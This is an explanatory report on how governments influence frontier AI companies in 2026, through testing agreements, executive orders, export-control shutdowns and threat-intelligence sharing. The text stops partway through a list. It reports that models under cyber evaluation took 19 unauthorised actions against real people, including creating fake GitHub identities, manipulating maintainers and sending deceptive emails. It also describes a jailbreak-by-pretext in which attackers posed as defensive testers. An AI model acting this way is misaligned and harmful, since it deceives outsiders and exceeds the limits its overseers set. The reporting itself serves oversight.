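# Government powers over AI companies: cooperation, information sharing, regulation and forced shutdown

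## The tools governments have over AI companies

Governments have many tools, or levers, for changing what private AI companies do, whether by request, reward, rule or force. These range from an official asking a company to delay a product to an agency ordering it to take a model out of service. Testing agreements, purchase contracts, reporting duties, fines and blacklists fall in between. Most recent cases are American because most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have their headquarters in the United States. Few of the levers began as AI law. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) sees American oversight growing mainly out of older legal powers and informal coordination.

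### The companies and the public bodies

Very few companies build frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), they are in the United States and China, which control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such systems. The main American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX (Grok). Leaders of all five and the head of the chip designer Nvidia met President Trump in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in models that anyone can download.

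Developers depend on cloud and chip firms. Amazon, for instance, both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so a government that wants to control the supply of chips has few firms to deal with.

No single American agency is in charge of AI companies. The Commerce Department comes closest. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, and a small testing centre within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examines models, often before the public can use them. The centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the administration adopted "super intelligence"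 as its word for AI, a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it.

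The security agencies gained a larger role on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looks after civilian government networks, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, with no outside body to catch errors.

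The Pentagon influences AI companies mostly as a customer, though procurement law also lets it exclude a supplier. Congress and the state legislatures write statutes, and the courts decide the limits of each of these bodies' powers. The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but has no power to license or ban them. China's regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration, approve public AI services before launch.

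### From training to users

Training a model uses thousands of chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but that a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Governments can find such large training runs because they take large data centres and a great deal of electricity. A copy of the finished weights is much harder to find, since the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

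Most American developers keep their best weights on servers they control and sell API access, which lets customers send prompts over the internet and receive answers. The company can monitor accounts, refuse requests and cut customers off, so a government can act through the company, sometimes within hours. This control has two weaknesses, jailbreaks and distillation. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. An article in Just Security observes that access to a public model may be enough to extract controlled technical information, so a foreign adversary who finds a universal jailbreak may not need the weights. Distillation is the training of one model on the answers of another, which can copy some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says officials might make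 the legal argument that a customer who can distil a model has, in effect, received the technology.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can no longer control its use through the company. Anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. How much this weakens governments' control over AI depends on how capable the open models are. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so these figures compare raw ability,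 and ordinary customers would get less help with such an attack from the closed models.

### Requests, contracts, orders and statutes

A government request has no legal force. The company can refuse, and a court normally has nothing to review because the government hasn't ordered anything. Companies may still comply because of what the government might do if they refuse. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models on military terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the defense secretary did not need to win in court, as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

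The government can set terms for what it buys, but they bind a company only if it signs the contract. A court can settle what the terms mean. If an agency punishes a company for refusing to sign, the company may have separate legal claims. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) describes the company's claims, including that the Pentagon retaliated against it for protected speech and exceeded the powers Congress had granted. A judge can hear both claims, even though nobody has a right to a government contract.

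An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on a company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's main AI order, from October 2023, lasted until Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409 creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company cannot sue to make agencies follow it. Its section on frontier models gives no authority for mandatory licensing, but this did not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. The Congressional Research Service suggests in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress may want to compare the two approaches.

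Statutes are slower to make and harder to undo. They can place general duties on every developer, and courts can review whether a statute is constitutional and whether an agency has complied with it. The United States has no federal statute of this kind for frontier models. Agencies can regulate particular uses, such as AI in aircraft or medical devices, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds no agency with authority to restrict frontier AI upstream of such uses, and concludes that broad regulation of model capabilities needs an act of Congress. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* sees somewhat more potential in existing laws, such as consumer-protection law and conditions on federal funding, but also expects that a robust regime would almost certainly require new legislation.

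Emergency and national-security powers also rest on statutes, but on ones that Congress passed in advance and in broad terms, leaving officials to decide when to act. Three matter most here:

- The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct companies to meet national defence needs. It lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it; the extension in force in early 2026 ran to that September.
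- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports the export rules. Under those rules the Commerce Department can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The rules also cover deemed exports, where a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country.

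Judges tend to defer to the executive on whether a security threat is real, but they are more willing to question whether a statute gives an agency the power it claims. That is a serious question for API access, because the customer never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department has itself treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of the model's technology. Rozenshtein adds that courts distrust claims of vast authority based on ambiguous wording, which is the ground on which the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

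### The enforcement pyramid

A theory of ordinary business regulation helps to put these levers in order. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which drew partly on Braithwaite's observation of inspectors in nursing homes and coal mines, proposed that a regulator should hold a range of sanctions arranged as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where the regulator tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes. Near the top it suspends the firm's licence, and at the peak it revokes the licence permanently. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

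Each level works partly because the regulator can escalate to the next one. Without that prospect, a rational firm would gain by putting off compliance and bargaining for easier terms. The middle levels matter because a regulator that can only close a firm down can seldom do so. The public would not accept so drastic a penalty for an ordinary offence, and firms know this. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons and no conventional army, which has to overreact or underreact when challenged.

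American federal power over frontier developers has roughly this defect. Officials have many mild tools, such as requests and voluntary testing, and some drastic ones, but few in between that were made for AI. In June 2026 they tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause a release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They then sent the export-control letter that took two models offline for everyone. The theory would have predicted that such an extreme sanction would stay unused. Officials probably used it because a confidential letter to a single company needs no hearing or vote and was therefore easy to send.

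The pyramid is also hard to apply to AI because escalating sanctions get a firm to comply only if it knows what the rules require. The threshold for covered models is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Congress would have to create both a credible evaluator and a separate legal power to act on its findings. Officials who lack that power use emergency tools that fit badly, and any remedies they impose without the evaluator have no tested finding to support them.

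The main tools compare as follows, from the base of the pyramid upwards. The speeds are approximate and assume that no court intervenes.

| Lever | Legal basis | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | None needed | Hours to days | The company can refuse |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements; Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of early access | Developers can stay out, and testers cannot block a release |
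| Sharing threat intelligence (information about attackers) | Mostly voluntary arrangements | Hours to days once a channel exists | Depends on trust and on what each side will disclose |
| Contract terms | Procurement law and the contract itself | Weeks to months | Cover only what the government buys |
| Reporting duties, audits and fines | Statutes such as the EU AI Act and California's frontier-model law | Years to pass, months to enforce | Slow, and bounded by jurisdiction |
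| Compulsory reports to government | DPA, Title VII | Weeks | Yield information without changing the model |
| Supply-chain risk designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Days | Congress aimed it at foreign infiltration, as Lee and colleagues note |
| Priority orders and compelled supply | DPA, Title I | Days | Unclear whether it can force a company to make a new product |
| Sanctions on dealings with foreigners | IEEPA | Days, once an emergency is in force | Exempts "informational materials" |
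| Shutdown by "is informed" letter | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Hours | May not reach API access at all |

### Why governments need the companies

Governments need AI developers to do some of their own work, unlike the regulator in Ayres and Braithwaite's nursing homes, which did not need the homes to do its job. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order itself asks CISA to help bring such models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for their cyber defence. Governments rely on developers' goodwill even to test models. According to NIST, developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that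 evaluators can see what the models can do.

This dependence weakens threats. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to its supply chain while also threatening to use a law that, as Rozenshtein remarks, would presuppose that the military could not do without the company's technology. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, expects the problem to grow as AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, because governments will have to give up more to restrain it and the companies will have more money and influence to oppose restraint. Competition has the opposite effect, because a government that can change suppliers can be harsher with any one of them. On the day the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

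Countries without a frontier developer have fewer options. When the two Anthropic models went offline in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no remedy under their contracts.

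## Voluntary cooperation: testing before release and informal requests

American officials have no general power to inspect an AI model before its developer releases it, so they have to ask. The leading developers have mostly agreed. In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from them to test their systems before release, a precedent noted by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The following year, the Commerce Department's testing centre began signing agreements with individual companies. The security agencies became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the company withheld the first version from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. Within two months Trump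 had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate review for models with such abilities.

### The June 2026 order, step by step

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the review. It has four steps:

1. The agencies write the classified benchmarks, which test a model's hacking ability, and set the threshold for covered models.
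2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

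The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts, so the public may wait longer. It also does not require officials to approve or reject a model. The administration gave up little by disclaiming mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits because, as Just Security argues, the courts would have immediately stopped a permit scheme without a statute behind it.

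The confidentiality terms mostly protect the developer. The order requires government access to meet conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to negotiation. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to scrutinise those details before they opt in. The security risk depends on the form of access. Defense One notes that the NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, or run a copy inside a government environment. The weights stay on the company's servers in the first arrangement, while the second requires the company to trust the government's security as well as its own.

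The limit on use matters because an agency that receives a model for safety testing may have other reasons to want it. The NSA, for example, is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One reports that the agency was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see whether the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

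Officials had first asked for more time. PixelMind AI, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting, cites Axios for a draft that asked developers to hand over new models 90 days before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted about 14 days, arguing that a three-month review would delay American models while foreign competitors released theirs freely. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a May report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The signed order gave the decision to the NSA and a consulting role to Commerce.

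Developers can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can assess it without their consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected soon after the signing that the NSA decides which models are covered using a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, which makes it hard to plan a release date. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency because their own governments could treat that as a security problem.

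### The framework that companies could not photograph

The White House presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August, three days after the deadline. The companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish it. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that they were essentially relying on memory. The order made the benchmarks secret but did not require the framework to be secret. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).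 The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it lets developers share models with foreign governments.

Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk. The document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework touches on internal use, which many earlier proposals for AI oversight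 left out. Officials from several agencies review the models and asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible.

That last request lets testers learn more about the product that customers will get, but a serious flaw is harder to fix when the launch is weeks away, and the 30 days are more likely to delay the release.

The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap. Nolan observes that the releases that worry Washington most, those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not reviewed. American officials could hardly have made Chinese companies take part, since the framework depends on developers wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion also covers American developers of open models, some of whom fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government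 approval.

It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. In August, Kosiba would not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. By December, VandeHei (2026) was reporting in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several. VandeHei does not name the models or the sources. If the report is right, officials have added the approval step that the order leaves out.

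### What testers see, and what companies can keep back

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under separate agreements with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The newer agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

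Some of CAISI's most visible findings concern Chinese open models, which it can download without anyone's consent. It has reported security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, but that its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

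The centre's freedom to publish is in doubt. A 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a press report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre continue, because open findings help other researchers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

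The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American framework, though still voluntary. Its access has also served purposes other than testing. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that British counterparts of the NSA have said they could use Mythos through the institute.

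Neither body can demand a model, so the developer largely decides whether testers get one, which version they get and for how long. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how this affected the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair, finding that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The British institute could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on the company's account. A tester with legal powers could have insisted on seeing the final configuration before release.

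Testing can also harm outsiders. In July, during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real systems. They are now building network controls and live monitoring. The finding is valuable because a company might not have volunteered it, but agreements between developers and testers do little for third parties.

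### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The most important American case came before the framework existed. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The delay lasted about twelve days. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

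Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, says the federal government vetted the partners. OpenAI's wording, that it shared the names, implies less control, because a company can share names without asking for approval. No public document settles the matter. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", and that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

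It cooperated only two weeks after the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, which may explain why. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* draws the lesson for other developers that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen.

### The request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request was already some weeks old. According to VandeHei, the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were making unexpectedly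 fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer, post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half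 of 2027.

The statement neither mentions a request to pause nor announces a pause. It defends testing models for these abilities and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public therefore has good evidence that the companies shared their findings and restricted access to them, but the evidence about what the agency asked them to stop is anonymous and contested.

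### Why companies agree

A company that receives a request can compare two costs. Let C be the cost of complying and B the benefits of complying. Let p be the chance that the government coerces the company if it refuses, and L the loss that coercion would bring. The company should agree when

C − B < p × L

Strictly, p is the extra risk of shutdown that comes from refusing to cooperate. A developer gains less by cooperating if officials might shut down its model anyway.

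Levi and colleagues warn that developers who stay out of the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners. Ropes & Gray also expect companies that refuse to join to face growing informal pressure and damage to their reputations, because voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a standard of care.

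Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of delay costs a company $4 million, cooperation brings benefits worth $20 million, and a forced shutdown would cost $800 million. The table gives the chance of coercion above which it pays to comply, for the three periods that companies and officials discussed in 2026.

| Delay requested | Cost less benefits | Complying pays if the chance of coercion exceeds |
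|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $36 million | 4.5% |
| 30 days | $100 million | 12.5% |
| 90 days | $340 million | 42.5% |

If the company puts the chance of coercion at 2 per cent, it refuses even the 14-day delay. If it then sees the government shut down a rival's model and raises its estimate to 15 per cent, it accepts 30 days, although neither the law nor the request has changed. It still refuses 90 days. A modest threat can secure a short delay but not a long one, which may partly explain why the length of the review mattered so much to both sides.

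Economists studied this kind of bargaining well before AI. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves to head off regulation. Consumers must spend resources to organise politically, and they have less to gain from doing so if companies clean up voluntarily. The paper tests the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals and finds that companies cut them more where membership of conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation, was higher.

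The polluters in that model feared legislation, which takes years and many votes, whereas an AI developer may be dealing with officials who can carry out the threat themselves with a letter. This makes the threat more believable and easier to misuse. But if a company expects a court to suspend an order quickly, L is smaller and the company can refuse more often. A federal judge did temporarily block parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

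The events of June fit the inequality. Anthropic refused a request before anyone had seen the government shut down a model, and OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks afterwards. But the companies had different products and different relations with the administration, so the comparison is weak evidence that the threat led OpenAI to agree.

The inequality also suggests that a request to pause research should be harder to enforce than a request to delay a product, because outsiders can see a launch but not easily what a company's researchers do with an unreleased model. A company that quietly continues its research therefore runs a smaller risk of coercion. The NSA reportedly wanted a small team to work closely with the agency, which would make sense as a way to check whether the companies were keeping to the terms.

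### Secret pressure and quick answers

Critics on the left and right argue that the word "voluntary" has become misleading. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which the administration sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the scheme could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

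They object partly to the lack of review. A company that is refused a licence can usually ask for reasons and appeal, but one that agrees to a request cannot, and it may not want to annoy officials it will need for its next release. Rivals, customers and voters may never learn that officials made a request. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly accepts one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and turns down the other's. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the present arrangement outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

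Defenders of informal cooperation can point to its speed and the information it produces, and the cryptography case is their best example. Officials could not have written a rule about these weaknesses in advance, because nobody outside the companies knew of them. The companies reported them, and the NSA responded sooner than even the companies had expected, publishing a warning and specific guidance for moving to safer encryption. VandeHei describes the NSA's role as something like a secret regulatory regime but considers the handling of this episode smart and proactive. A company might have been slower to report its discovery to a regulator that could fine it for making the discovery.

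This is a good argument for asking companies before ordering them, but a much weaker one for keeping the terms secret. Officials have reason to hide the details of a hacking benchmark, and a company has reason to hide an unreleased model, but neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the rules for choosing partners or the number of releases that officials have asked companies to delay. The government could publish all three and still make urgent requests by telephone. Congress could also require officials to record such requests and disclose them later, so that courts and legislators could examine the pressure on companies without slowing the first response.

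## Sharing threat intelligence between AI companies and governments

AI developers routinely share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers that others can use to defend themselves. The two companies' warning about weak encryption was a large and unusual example. A developer can see what its customers ask its models to do, while an intelligence agency may know that some of those customers work for a foreign army. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. Officials therefore learn much of what they know about the misuse of AI from the companies.

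### What each side can offer

Companies mainly contribute what they see in their own systems, and governments contribute what their spies and investigators learn.

| Information | Example | Usual direction | Use to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack methods | A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware | Company to other developers and government | Test and repair safeguards |
| Account clusters | Hundreds of accounts with the same payment details | Company to other developers | Look for the same group among its own customers |
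| Infrastructure | Internet addresses and malicious websites | Both directions | Block them |
| Software vulnerabilities | A flaw that a model finds in a widely used program | Company to government and the program's maker | Write and install a patch |
| Warnings about hostile groups | A foreign service's plan to steal model weights | Government to company | Watch for the group and protect the target |

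The internet addresses attackers use are easy to share, but attackers can replace them within hours. A description of how an attack group works stays useful for longer, although someone has to read it and decide what to change. American law requires companies to remove personal details from what they share through the main federal scheme, so any report of a named user to the police has to be made outside it.

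### From a suspicious account to other people's defences

In November 2025 Anthropic described a case it had detected in mid-September, when it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It spent about ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified targeted organisations and passed information to the authorities. The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number. The attackers got Claude to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work by presenting it as a security firm's defensive testing.

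Security researchers complained that Anthropic's public report left out the addresses, file signatures and similar details they needed to search their own networks. Anthropic may have given these details to the victims or the authorities privately. It did not say what the authorities did with its information. The most visible official response was a House committee's request that Anthropic's chief executive testify.

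Companies and agencies can share such details much faster than by publishing a report. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary programme run by CISA, the civilian cyber agency. A participant signs an agreement and sets up a server connected to its security equipment. When an agency or company submits an indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, CISA's server sends it to the participants, whose machines can act on it at once. Most indicators come from government agencies.

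In February 2025, OpenAI found and banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to search Western social media for calls to protest against China, and its operators claimed to send their findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI's investigators had no access to the tool, which they believed ran on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. The company could stop the group from using ChatGPT to improve the tool but could not switch the tool off.

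The largest published figures concern distillation. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed, so a company checking one account at a time might see nothing wrong. It has to find the pattern shared by thousands of accounts, and a rival that knows the pattern can search for it too. It is less clear than in the espionage case whether the Chinese state directed any of this.

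### Sharing between rivals

AI developers share threat intelligence most formally through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants, but not SpaceX.

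The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to repair its own safeguards, but not to improve its product in other ways. The Forum kept the agreement narrow so that the information would reach the teams able to use it and companies would keep taking part.

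The Frontier Model Forum's first-year update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that these helped them improve their models. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share or whether they withhold their most embarrassing discoveries. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments.

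Members extended their cooperation to distillation in April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. But they were unsure how much antitrust law let them share, according to The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, which retells the Bloomberg story. Their caution is understandable, because competition authorities are suspicious when the largest firms in a market share information about customers and then cut off the same ones, and these customers are also competitors. FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank, called the arrangement a strong first step but wanted more explicit government oversight so that the companies could share more.

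The potential gain is large because attackers use more than one company's models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into poorly protected devices. Suppose that a hostile group has accounts with three companies and that each has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it in a given month (the numbers are invented). If the companies tell each other nothing, the chance that all three catch the group is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If one company's discovery lets the other two find the group as well, the chance becomes

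1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 66%

The actual improvement would be smaller, because a group that hides well from one company probably hides well from the others, and because a company can't always match a rival's evidence to its own customers.

### The government's channels

CISA had a channel for AI companies before the June 2026 order. In January 2025, the AI arm of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published instructions for reporting attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). The agency works with technology companies through the collaborative. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for a dedicated information-sharing and analysis centre, partly to deal with distillation. Many industries have such centres, usually run by the companies themselves.

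CISA has since been sending out fewer alerts, according to Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He told Roll Call that the reason was cuts in staff and money (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). NIST has also cut back, and now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities in its public database.

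The newest channel is the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the NSA, CISA and industry help to run. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle and announced that it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities. AI models find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to reduce this waste in four steps:

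1. Companies and agencies coordinate their scanning and submit the vulnerabilities that their models find.
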